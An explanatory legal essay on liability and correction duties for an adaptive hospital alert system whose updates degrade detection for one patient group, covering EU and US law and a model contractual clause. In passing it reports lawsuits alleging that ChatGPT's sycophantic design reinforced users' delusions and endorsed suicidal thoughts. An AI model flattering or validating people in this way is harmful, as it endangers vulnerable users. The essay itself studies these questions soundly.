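An authority's order to restore an earlier version protects future patients but does not compensate those the system has already injured. Suppose one patient in the harmed group deteriorated in the sixth month without an alert, reached intensive care late and now has permanent injuries. If she sues the provider over a defective product, she generally has to prove her injury, a defect and that the defect caused the injury. European and American courts sometimes find a product defective even when the claimant can't identify the specific fault. Causation may be harder to prove, because she has to show that the launch version would probably have caught her case and that an alert would have helped.

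### Software and updates under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, however careful they were. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Member states have to pass their own laws to put it into effect. Germany's parliament was still considering a bill in June 2026, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). It is not yet clear how courts will interpret the new rules.

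Under the directive, software counts as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

For adaptive systems, the biggest change concerns defects that arise after release. Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Article 11 of the new directive keeps this defence except when the defect comes from software, updates, a lack of necessary safety updates or a substantial modification, and the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The hospital provider therefore can't defend itself by showing that the system worked equally well for everyone at launch.

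The provider could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the provider controlled the product. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, even if the provider did not have it. The defence would probably fail here, because testing each version by group is a known method and would have revealed the fall. If the patients share a trait that nobody thought to list, the provider has a better argument, but a court could reply that a search for unlisted groups might have found them. Member states may restrict or remove this defence.

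The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Discrimination and pure economic loss (losing money without any injury or damage) do not trigger liability on their own. Neither drivers who overpaid at German petrol stations nor a borrower whom a bank's software rejected because of ethnicity could claim under the directive. They would need other laws, such as competition or equality law.

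Claimants also face time limits that fit adaptive systems badly. They have three years to sue once they know, or should know, of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but their right generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, and recital 40 applies this to modifications that come from an AI system's continuous learning. But under the AI Act, changes that a provider planned in its initial assessment are not substantial. If courts use the same test here, a patient injured in 2038 by an update released that year under the provider's change control plan might be too late to sue over a system that her hospital bought in 2027.

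### When a product that learns is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The patient does not have to find an error in the code. A court considers all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning, the foreseeable effect of other products used alongside it, and any recall or other safety intervention. If the product is meant to prevent harm, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm, whose function is similar to the hospital system's.

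Recital 32 goes further, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret unclear articles, but they can't create a right that the articles do not contain or override their wording. So although Recital 32, read alone, would make the provider pay for almost any harm that results from learning, the patient must still prove a defect under Article 10, and Article 7 treats learning as one circumstance among several in assessing defectiveness. She can use the recital to answer a provider that blames the software for having learned something by itself.

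The provider would reply that no warning system catches everyone and that this one now catches slightly more patients than before. It could also cite Article 7(3), which says a product isn't defective merely because a better one, explicitly including an update, has already reached the market or reaches it later. So the patient can't rely only on showing that the launch version was better for her. She could argue that people are entitled to expect that a safety product won't become twice as likely to miss them because of its maker's own updates, especially when neither they nor their nurses can tell. This seems the stronger argument, although a court might give more weight to the overall improvement.

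### Getting evidence and using the presumptions

The provider holds most of the evidence. Under Article 9 of the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. According to the directive's recitals, this includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying the evidence it already has. One such document could be a table of the cases the system missed, broken down by group and system version. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

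Our patient's first obstacle is making her claim plausible. She knows only that she became ill and that nobody received an alert. The system already missed one in five deteriorating patients at launch, so a missed alert alone doesn't show that the updates were at fault. She may never suspect the updates unless the provider, a hospital or an authority has published the results for her group.

She would also want the provider to replay her readings through the launch version. A court could order the provider to hand over her readings, but running a new test may go beyond compiling existing evidence. Her lawyers could ask for access to both versions so that their own expert could run the test. If the provider has deleted the launch version, the duty to disclose may not help her, since it covers only evidence the provider has. A provider could therefore benefit from keeping poor records. Recital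 46 partly addresses this by letting a court presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires, but her expert would still need a working copy of the model to run the test.

Article 10 contains five presumptions, all of which the provider may rebut.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Effect in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Helps if the provider withholds its results by group |
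| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect | Helps only if the fall to 60% broke such a rule, which the provider would dispute |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury | A defect | Little help, since one missed alert looks like any other |
| The product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect | A causal link | Helps once she has established the defect, since late treatment is a typical result of a missed alert |
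| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Probably her best option |

For the last of these, she has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works. Recital 48 lists machine learning as one source of such difficulty. The provider might respond that she doesn't need a presumption because the saved versions make proof easy. That argument would be harder to make if the provider had refused to let her expert use them.

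### Pacemakers that nobody had shown to be faulty

The EU's Court of Justice had already allowed some claims without proof that the individual product was faulty. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), German doctors had replaced two patients' pacemakers after the manufacturer warned that the model might fail early, and the patients' insurer sued for the cost. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, an expert put the risk of early failure at 17 to 20 times the normal level, but nobody had established that either patient's device was defective.

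The court held that if products in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective. It emphasised how vulnerable the patients were and how much harm a failure could do. The manufacturer also had to pay for the replacement operations, because it had recommended that surgeons consider them.

A related case concerned implanted defibrillators, for which the manufacturer had recommended only deactivating a magnetic switch. The Court of Justice left the German courts to decide whether surgery was necessary. Noerr's *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015) notes that the known failure rate was four in 46,000, or less than 0.01%, so the risk need not be high when a failure could kill. However, neither court set a minimum risk, and Noerr doubts that the rulings extend far beyond implants.

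In our example, a software version is the closest equivalent to a production series. All 40 hospitals run the same version, so the patient could use results from all of them to show a raised risk for people with her disease. Recital 30 of the new directive supports part of this approach, because it lets a court find a product defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. The provider would stress that the version is safer for most patients, which was not true of the pacemakers.

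Sanchez Graells objects in *Don't skip a beat* that manufacturers may pass the cost of such liability on to patients, some of whom could no longer afford the devices. An AI provider might react by locking its system so that it stops adapting. In the hospital example, locking the system would have led to 19 more missed cases a month outside the group.

*Boston Scientific* also doesn't relieve our patient of having to connect her injury to the updates. The insurer in that case didn't have to show that either pacemaker would have failed, because it claimed the cost of removing a risk, and the risk itself was the reason for the surgery.

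### Evidence short of scientific consensus

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered how strong that connection must be in *N. W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur MSD and Others* (2017). A Frenchman, Mr W, received a hepatitis B vaccine between late 1998 and mid-1999. He fell ill in August 1999, and doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis in November 2000. He and his family sued in 2006. A Paris appeal court dismissed the claim, partly because scientists had not agreed that the vaccine could cause the disease.

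The Court of Justice ruled that claimants do not need conclusive proof from medical research. A national court may rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence if that evidence makes a defect the most plausible explanation for the injury. Such evidence might include a short time between vaccination and illness, no personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of reports of similar cases. But national law may not treat a fixed list of such facts as automatic proof, because that would shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. The Court left the French courts to decide Mr W's claim.

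The ruling helps people when research is inconclusive, but the evidence it mentions can mislead. Some people will by coincidence develop multiple sclerosis soon after receiving any common vaccine, and the number of reported cases means little unless we know how many to expect. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes the judgment as a precursor to the new directive's presumptions. Those presumptions carry a similar risk of blaming a harmless product.

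Our patient could still lose her claim, although her evidence is better than Mr W's in one respect. Replay and results from 40 hospitals can show that the updates increased missed cases in her group.

### Why proof for the group may fail for one patient

Based on the group's figures alone, the chance that the updates caused any one missed patient to deteriorate is about 25%, as explained earlier. American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. According to Recital 48, EU countries often require a high degree of probability.

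At the six-month rate, the system would miss 240 patients in the group over a year, and the updates would cause 60 of them to deteriorate. If every missed patient sued with only these figures, each could show a 25% chance that the updates had harmed them, and all would lose. The provider would pay nothing for 60 injuries that everyone agreed it had caused. Lowering the standard of proof to 25% would make it pay all 240 patients for those 60 injuries.

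If replaying the case shows that the launch version would also have missed the patient's condition, her claim over the updates fails. If the launch version would have caught it, her chance rises only to 50%, so she also needs evidence that treatment would have worked.

Medical records may provide evidence of whether losing an alert harmed a particular patient. Suppose that five of the ten patients a month who lost an alert had slowly developing illnesses, for which an alert prevents deterioration 80% of the time, and the other five had fast ones, for which it does so 20% of the time. Under the American more-likely-than-not standard, the five patients with slow illnesses could win, and on average the updates would have harmed four of them. The other five would lose, although on average the updates would have harmed one of them. A court that required a high degree of probability might reject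 even the claims of patients with slow illnesses.

The directive could change the result when the evidence is balanced, because the side with the burden of proof loses at exactly 50%. If the patient has established a defect and the injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes causation, and the provider must rebut that presumption. The provider can easily do so for patients whom the launch version would also have missed. For the others, it would have to show that treatment would probably have failed, and national law will determine how strong that evidence must be.

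Courts in France and some American states can instead award part of the damages for a lost chance of recovery. Our patient might then receive half of her loss once replay showed that she lost an alert. This would bring the provider's total payments closer to the harm it caused, but people the updates harmed would receive too little, and some others would receive money for injuries they would have had anyway. A no-fault fund, which the next section covers, could avoid some of these disputes.

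### The American malfunction doctrine

In the United States, Section 3 of the American Law Institute's Restatement lets a court infer that a product was defective without proof of the specific defect if two conditions hold. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not be solely the result of causes other than a defect that existed at the time of sale or distribution. The standard example is a nearly new blender that shatters while someone is making a milkshake. The injured person doesn't have to show whether the glass was weak or the blades were loose.

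Our patient would struggle to meet either condition. A missed case does not ordinarily result from a defect, because the system missed one in five cases at launch while working as promised. The inference also covers only defects that existed when the provider sold or distributed the product. The launch version worked as well for her group as for anyone else, so she would have to persuade the court that each monthly update was a new distribution.

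Replay could show that the system would have sent an alert about her without the update, but a missed case would still not be the kind of incident that ordinarily indicates a defect. The doctrine would suit a clearer failure, such as a newly installed system that sent no alerts for a night while the hospital's network and staff were working normally.

### AI cases in American courts

American courts have mostly considered design and warnings in AI cases, and have decided little about systems that change after release. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a design claim against Character Technologies to go ahead. The claimant's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after allegedly becoming obsessed with the company's chatbot. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that product liability did not apply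 because the chatbot was software, not a tangible good.

The court rejected the general argument that software can't be a product, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). The ruling decided only whether the case could continue. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits, and says it is still an open question whether the chatbot is a product.

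In August 2025 a jury awarded $243 million in a case about Tesla's Autopilot. The driver, who admitted that his phone had distracted him, went through an intersection in Florida at about 62 mph in 2019. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. Wood Smith Henning & Berman's *Benavides v. Tesla* explains that the judge dismissed the manufacturing defect claim but let the jury consider the design and the warnings. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

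The claimants therefore won without proving that the car departed from Tesla's intended design, and the driver's mistake did not free Tesla from liability. A hospital provider that blames a nurse for missing other signs of illness could face a similar result. Tesla has appealed, so the verdict may not stand. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) argues that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt non-standard features.

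Plaintiffs in a group of California cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and they blame its "sycophantic design", according to the National Law Review. Another article in that publication questions whether a design claim can work when nobody can link an answer to particular programming. That difficulty may be smaller when a harmful version replaced a safer one. If a claimant could tie an injury to OpenAI's April 2025 update, she could offer the previous version as the alternative design without explaining what the update had changed inside the model. She would still have to show that the older version would probably have responded differently to the same conversation.

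OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the user's plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. The case concerns a danger from one user, so even a ruling for OpenAI might have little bearing on whether a company must warn when its own figures show that its product has become less safe.

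### Duties to monitor and warn after sale

A claim over a late warning may suit our patient better than a claim over a defect. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller can be liable for failing to warn after a sale, even if the product was not defective when sold. The test is whether a reasonable seller would have given a warning, and four conditions must hold:

- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk
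- it can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning
- the risk is serious enough to justify the effort

The provider can identify all 40 hospitals, contact them within a day and tell them to check patients with the kidney disease more often. The main dispute would be about when it should have known about the problem. The cumulative-sum chart raised an alarm in the fourth month, but testing each version on 400 past cases would probably have revealed the problem in the second. According to the commentary on section 10, constant monitoring is too burdensome for most sellers, but courts traditionally expect it from makers of prescription drugs and devices. The patient deteriorated in the sixth month, so she has a good argument on either date.

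She would also need evidence that the hospital would have acted on a warning and that earlier treatment would have helped. She may not need to prove that the launch version would have detected her illness, because a nurse making extra checks might have noticed it even if both versions missed it. Not every American state accepts a duty to warn after sale, and the Restatement generally imposes no duty to recall a product unless a law or authority requires a recall.

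European claimants may bring fault claims alongside claims under the product liability directive. In *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*, a woman received a vaccine in March 2003 and later blamed it for a progressive illness. French courts dismissed her claims as too late, and after further appeals the case reached the Court of Justice, which ruled on 26 March 2026 (Dilworth, 2026, *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*). Chambers explains that the court allowed a separate claim for keeping a product on the market despite a known safety defect, or for neglecting a duty of care over its risks. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of Limitation Periods under the PLD* also lists failure to exercise appropriate vigilance as a ground. The case arose under the 1985 law, but the new directive also preserves national claims on grounds other than a defect. Such a claim might help a patient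 whose ten-year period for suing under the directive had run out, depending on national time limits.

Germany has one of the clearest versions of this duty. Its courts require a manufacturer to collect complaints and look for dangers that appear once people use the product. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice extended the duty to dangerous combinations of products, in a case about a Honda motorcycle fitted with another company's fairing. By similar reasoning, the hospital provider might have to watch for problems involving the tool that schedules patients' readings. A court could find the provider at fault if it never checked results by group, but the patient would still have to show that proper monitoring would have prevented her injury.

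German law imposes a weaker duty to repair. In a 2008 case about care beds, the Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer must protect people from the danger but does not generally have to fit safer parts at its own expense. A warning is often enough, unless there is reason to think it will not protect those at risk. Our patient could argue that this exception applies to adaptive software, because a hospital that has been warned can order more checks, but only the provider can restore the version that would have alerted staff.

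## How to define a duty to correct outcomes so that it can be met and enforced

Courts usually act only after an injury, and they may decide that a warning was enough. A legislature or regulator could instead require the provider to correct harmful results as they appear, and the 40 hospitals could write the same duty into their contracts. Whoever drafts the duty has to specify how much harm triggers it, what the provider must achieve, and how anyone can check whether the provider has achieved it.

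### Choosing a baseline

The drafter first needs a standard to measure harm against. Suppose nurses using a paper scoring chart would catch 55% of deteriorating patients in every group, and the best rival system would catch 85%.

| Baseline | Sensitivity required | Harmed group, at 60% | Other patients, at 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human practice | 55% | 5 points above | 27 points above |
| Launch performance | 80% | 20 points below | 2 points above |
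| Best available system | 85% | 25 points below | 3 points below |

The provider could let misses in the group double under the human baseline without having a duty to correct them. The best-available baseline would have put it in breach at launch, and a rival's new release could immediately put every other provider in breach.

Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, draws a distinction that helps with this choice. Monitoring can reduce mistakes measured against a baseline, or it can help raise the baseline. In surgery, this is the difference between avoiding botched operations and improving techniques. Price wants monitoring to serve both aims and accepts that the line between them is sometimes unclear.

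Penalties are much better suited to preventing errors than to forcing improvements that a provider does not yet know how to make. A provider whose updates lower sensitivity for one group by 20 points has made the system worse for those patients, and may still have the earlier version that would restore it. A provider that has not yet worked out how to reach 85% sensitivity has not caused such a loss. Performance at launch is therefore the best starting point for defining the duty.

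The baseline should not rise automatically with every improvement. If 82% became the new minimum for patients outside the group, the provider would risk a penalty for returning them to 80% and might hesitate to make improvements. The baseline also should not be the previous version, because small changes between versions can add up to a large one. Price describes this weakness in the FDA's most common route to market, where a new device must be substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Device B can be equivalent to A, and C to B, while C differs greatly from A.

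If the system had caught only 50% of the group from the start, a baseline set at launch performance would leave the provider with nothing to correct, so the drafter should add the standard of human practice as a minimum. Launch performance will also look poor after several years of medical progress, so an independent clinician could raise the baseline every two years, with each increase applying only to future months.

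### Thresholds, groups and effort

A legal duty needs a more reliable trigger than an internal check does. The cumulative-sum chart is a better trigger than a rule based on one month's figure, because it would raise only slightly more than one false alarm a year across 20 groups the size of the harmed one. American vehicle law leaves courts to decide what counts as a significant number of failures, but a drafter who knows how the hospitals measure sensitivity can specify a numerical threshold in the duty itself.

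The duty should set a minimum for each group rather than a limit on the gap between groups. If the rule allowed a gap of 5 points, the provider could comply by leaving the harmed group at 60% and letting everyone else fall to 65%. The system would then miss about 160 more patients a month, with no benefit to anyone.

The drafter also has to decide whether the provider must succeed or only try. French lawyers distinguish an obligation of means, such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient with care, from an obligation of result, such as a carrier's duty to deliver a parcel. A provider could meet a duty to try by retraining three times and documenting each attempt, even if detection in the group stayed at 60%. But a duty to succeed may be impossible to meet if patients have changed so much that no version, including the launch version, now catches more than 65% of them.

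Replaying current cases through saved versions of the system can show which kind of duty is fair. If a saved version meets the target, the provider can reasonably be required to meet it. If none does, the provider should have to use the best version it has and protect patients in other ways, such as by paying for extra nurse checks.

Each correction should end when new cases show that the group has recovered. The duty should continue until the last hospital stops using the system. Otherwise a provider could escape the duty by announcing that it no longer supports the product.

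### The responsibility gap

One reason to place this duty on the provider is that it can pool results from 40 hospitals, replay cases and restore an old version, while a hospital can do little except switch the alerts off. The provider also profits from adaptation, because a product that improves with use is easier to sell, so it is fair that the provider bears the cost when the learning goes wrong.

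Without such a duty, there may be no one responsible for the harm. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

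Machines that learn can cause harm that is hard to blame on either the operator or the manufacturer. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great financial cost. The operator did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do once it had changed its own settings. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make errors, so nobody can treat each one as a product flaw. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot bridge.

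This is a good argument against blaming someone for a single surprising act, but a weaker one against requiring them to correct the outcome. Perhaps nobody at the provider could have predicted that kidney patients would lose alerts. By the fourth month, however, the provider had a chart that showed a problem and a saved version that worked better for these patients, so it had both the knowledge and the choice that Matthias requires.

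The Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* similarly argues that a company deserves less blame for a harm it could not have foreseen, but still has "duties of response", which include rapid repair, open communication and fair compensation. The article also expresses doubt that a responsibility gap exists in business at all, because the company that deploys an AI system usually controls its goals, safeguards and monitoring. The 40 hospitals, however, control neither the training nor the choice of version. Some of the gap remains even for the provider, because a duty to correct does not help patients harmed before anyone could have noticed.

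### Impossible duties and locked systems

One objection is that nobody can have a duty to do something they cannot do. The fallback for cases where no version of the system reaches the target answers most of this objection. The drafter should also not hold the provider responsible for other people's work. The provider controls whether the system raises an alert but not whether a nurse responds, so the system's sensitivity is a fairer measure of the provider's performance than patient deaths.

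Hospitals may also struggle to do their part. Price points out that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so poorer hospitals may be unable to afford it. The duty should therefore require only records from hospitals and leave the analysis to the provider. Price also suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the large US public health insurance programmes, could link payment for using AI to sharing performance data.

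Another objection is that a duty to correct could lead providers to stop adapting their systems, just as Sundholm expects the FDA's repeated reviews to push many developers towards locked systems. In the hospital example, a system locked at launch would have missed more patients overall.

The best way to stop providers from escaping the duty by freezing their products is to apply it to locked systems as well, since these also drift. A fixed baseline helps too, because the provider keeps the benefit of any improvement above it. It is harder to deal with a provider that might narrow the system's intended use to exclude patients for whom it performs poorly. If kidney patients were excluded, for example, they would get no alerts at all, yet the provider's figures would improve.

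### Evidence that providers create against themselves

A company that looks for harm may produce evidence that an authority later uses against it. In November 2026, the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to control harmful recommendations. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. The Commission objected that TikTok had not analysed these problems properly or set suitable safeguards, but another company's lawyers might still conclude that it is safer not to look for harm.

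Price calls mandatory disclosure of safety information almost entirely good, since developers already have to make their products safe. That is true only if developers cannot reduce what they must disclose by measuring less. A duty to correct harmful outcomes therefore also requires a duty to look for them. The provider would have to test every listed group each month, and the deadline for correction would run from the day the required test would have shown a problem, even if no one ran it.

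Protecting those who report honestly would also help. Gailmard and colleagues suggest shielding companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. They also suggest offering access to pooled industry-wide data as a reward for reporting. Four of the 11 American reporting systems they compare give some of the people who report protection from civil liability. For medicines and devices, the protection covers clinicians who report voluntarily but not manufacturers, who must report.

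How courts treat a correction can also affect whether a company risks making one. In American federal courts, an injured person generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the product was defective. The EU's new product liability directive protects companies less, because it lists recalls and other safety interventions among the circumstances a court considers when deciding whether a product is defective.

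If a legal shield for providers kept the monthly figures secret, injured patients would lose their best evidence. It would be better to waive fines for harm that the provider reports and corrects on time, but let patients see the figures. The provider would still worry about compensation claims, which a no-fault fund could make more predictable.

### No-fault compensation

Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can spread the cost through taxes and insurance. The United States does this for vaccine injuries through the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents. A table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If a claimant's injury fits the table, the programme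 presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. Other claimants have to prove causation, which can take years.

A fund for the hospital system could use replay instead of the table. It would pay any patient who deteriorated without an alert if the launch version would have raised one. At the six-month rate, it would pay ten patients a month in the harmed group, or 120 a year. The updates caused about 60 of them to deteriorate, but nobody can tell which 60, so the fund would pay them all. At £50,000 each, this would cost £6 million a year, or £25 for each patient the system scores. About half of the money would go to people who would have deteriorated anyway, but nobody would have to argue over what caused each case.

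The vaccine scheme would be a poor model for financing the fund. Its tax does not depend on how safe a manufacturer's vaccine is, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the 1986 law bars claims over a vaccine's design. Manufacturers therefore have less financial reason to improve their designs. An AI fund should charge each provider for its own extra misses. A provider that restored the old version after one month at 60% would then pay £500,000 instead of £6 million.

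### Platform risks under the Digital Services Act

The EU already imposes a duty tied to outcomes on the largest online platforms and search engines, those that at least about 10% of the EU's population use each month. These companies must assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, public health and users' well-being. Companies must then reduce these risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or accept binding commitments from them instead.

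The Digital Services Act now covers ChatGPT, because the Commission added it to the list as a search engine in August 2026. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems would usually not apply to ChatGPT's flattery of users.

TikTok's "For You" feed is the closest parallel to an adaptive system that harms people without malfunctioning. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more the feed recommends similar ones. This can harm people who keep seeing videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The feed worked as its designers intended, and the Commission did not need to find a software error.

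The European Commission judged TikTok's safeguards by their results. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission considered the "not interested" button ineffective at reducing how often the feed recommends harmful content. It wants TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences and stop using viewing time to choose videos. In an earlier case about addictive design, the Commission raised a similar objection to the one-hour daily limit for teenagers, calling its warnings "easy to dismiss" (Euronews, 2026). Both findings are preliminary, and TikTok calls those on its feed "fundamentally inaccurate".

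A case against Meta comes even closer to a duty to succeed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission bases its preliminary finding partly on the risk staying largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments, and partly on specific weaknesses, such as poor tools for reporting scams.

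In a final decision in July 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. The company had broken separate duties to assess risks and to reduce them (PPC Land, 2026). Traders had found ways around its checks, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). AliExpress plans to appeal (DW, 2026).

A platform must look for a risk and reduce it even when the cause of the harm is unclear, and the Commission does not have to explain what went wrong inside the software. But the Act sets no baseline, so nobody can say in advance how many scam advertisements would be few enough, and a company may learn what "effective" means only from a decision against it. Such a decision can take years; the AliExpress fine came 28 months after the investigation opened.

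The annual reports do not fill this gap either. Scott and Jahangir note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that the reports and audits do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. For example, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. Outside audits do not guarantee that companies will correct problems. Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and the company again refused to introduce age verification across its site.

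### Disparate impact in American law

American discrimination law offers a more precise test. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer may break the law by using a requirement that disproportionately excludes Black workers, even if it did not intend to discriminate. This is called *disparate impact*. Under the version that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, a case has three steps:

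1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The 1991 law also covers cases where the cause of harm is unclear. If a worker shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. Someone rejected by hiring software would then not have to show which of its inputs caused the harm.

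Federal guidelines from 1978 set a rough threshold, under which agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The guidelines do not cover hospital alerts, but the six-month version would fail the same test, since 60 / 82 = 0.73. The test can also mislead, because a system that caught 95% of one group and 80% of another would pass, at 0.84, although it missed four times the share of patients in the second group.

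The third step is especially suited to adaptive systems because a saved version is an alternative that already exists. If the harmed patients shared an ethnicity and the provider cited the new version's better average, the patients could respond that running both versions would catch at least as many people in total. The provider would have a stronger defence if the extra false alarms overwhelmed nurses, or if the only alternative was a full rollback that would do more harm to other patients.

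Federal enforcement of rules against disparate impact has largely stopped. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told staff to close complaints based on disparate impact alone, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling already prevented individuals from suing under such rules, so hospital patients have little legal recourse.

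Workers are in a better position because an executive order cannot repeal the 1991 law. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed older job applicants to pursue a collective claim that Workday's screening software had disadvantaged them because of their age.

Disparate-impact claims can also lead to a correction without a diagnosis. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, settled such a claim in 2024 without anyone having to establish why its scores came out as they did. It agreed to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring applicants who use housing vouchers unless an independent expert validated the score. The Blog of the APA mistakenly lists SafeRent among businesses that courts found responsible.

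### A model clause for the hospital system

The clause below combines the Digital Services Act's duty to look for risks with the numerical thresholds and saved alternatives that make a breach easier to prove.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Sensitivity at launch, which is 80% in every listed group. Later gains do not raise it. An independent clinician may raise it every two years, for future months only. |
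| Search | The provider tests every listed group each month and searches for unlisted groups every three months. Any group whose harm the next month's patients confirm joins the list. |
| Trigger | The cumulative-sum chart for a listed group passes its limit, or would have done if the provider had kept the chart. The cause does not matter. |
| Deadline | The provider has one working day to stop updates and tell the hospitals, five days to make an interim correction, and 30 days to reach 75% in the group on 400 past cases. |
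| Permitted corrections | Any change that keeps every other listed group at 75% or above and raises false alarms by no more than 10%. Warnings alone do not count, and neither does excluding the group. If no version reaches 75%, the provider uses the best one and pays for extra checks by nurses. |
| Proof of compliance | An outside statistician confirms from hospital records that the system caught at least 75% of the next 400 cases in the group. |
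| Penalty | The provider pays no fine for harm that it reports and corrects on time. Patients may still use the figures to claim compensation. |
| End | Each correction ends when the provider has proved compliance. The duty ends when the last hospital stops using the system. |

In the six-month decline, the chart would pass its limit in the fourth month. The provider could then use the launch version for the harmed group only, which would meet the target without harming other patients. The provider would not have to explain why the later versions had failed.

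The proof takes eight months to collect but is fairly reliable. A system with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail less than 1% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 70% would pass about 2% of the time. The statistician would also have to correct for successful treatment, as described earlier.

A provider could still satisfy this clause while patients continued to suffer, because the clause counts a patient as caught if an alert comes at any time before the deterioration. Suppose the provider retrains the system until a version catches 40 of the group's 50 patients, but 20 of those alerts come only minutes ahead, too late for treatment to help. If half of timely alerts prevent deterioration, this version would prevent it in ten patients a month. The six-month version, with 30 timely alerts, prevented it in 15. The provider would have gone from breach to compliance while five more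 patients a month deteriorated. It might not have intended this, because its engineers may have kept the first version that passed the test.

The drafter could count only alerts that arrive at least four hours ahead, but other loopholes would remain. A broader safeguard is to count how many patients in the group deteriorate. That would be about 30 a month with the launch version, 35 with the six-month version and 40 after the false correction. Over three months, the false correction would lead to about 120 cases instead of the launch version's 90, a difference very unlikely to occur by chance.

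Staffing and the severity of patients' illnesses also affect this count, so it would not prove that the provider had broken the clause. But it should be enough for the hospitals or an authority to reopen the correction, even if the provider has met every number in the table.
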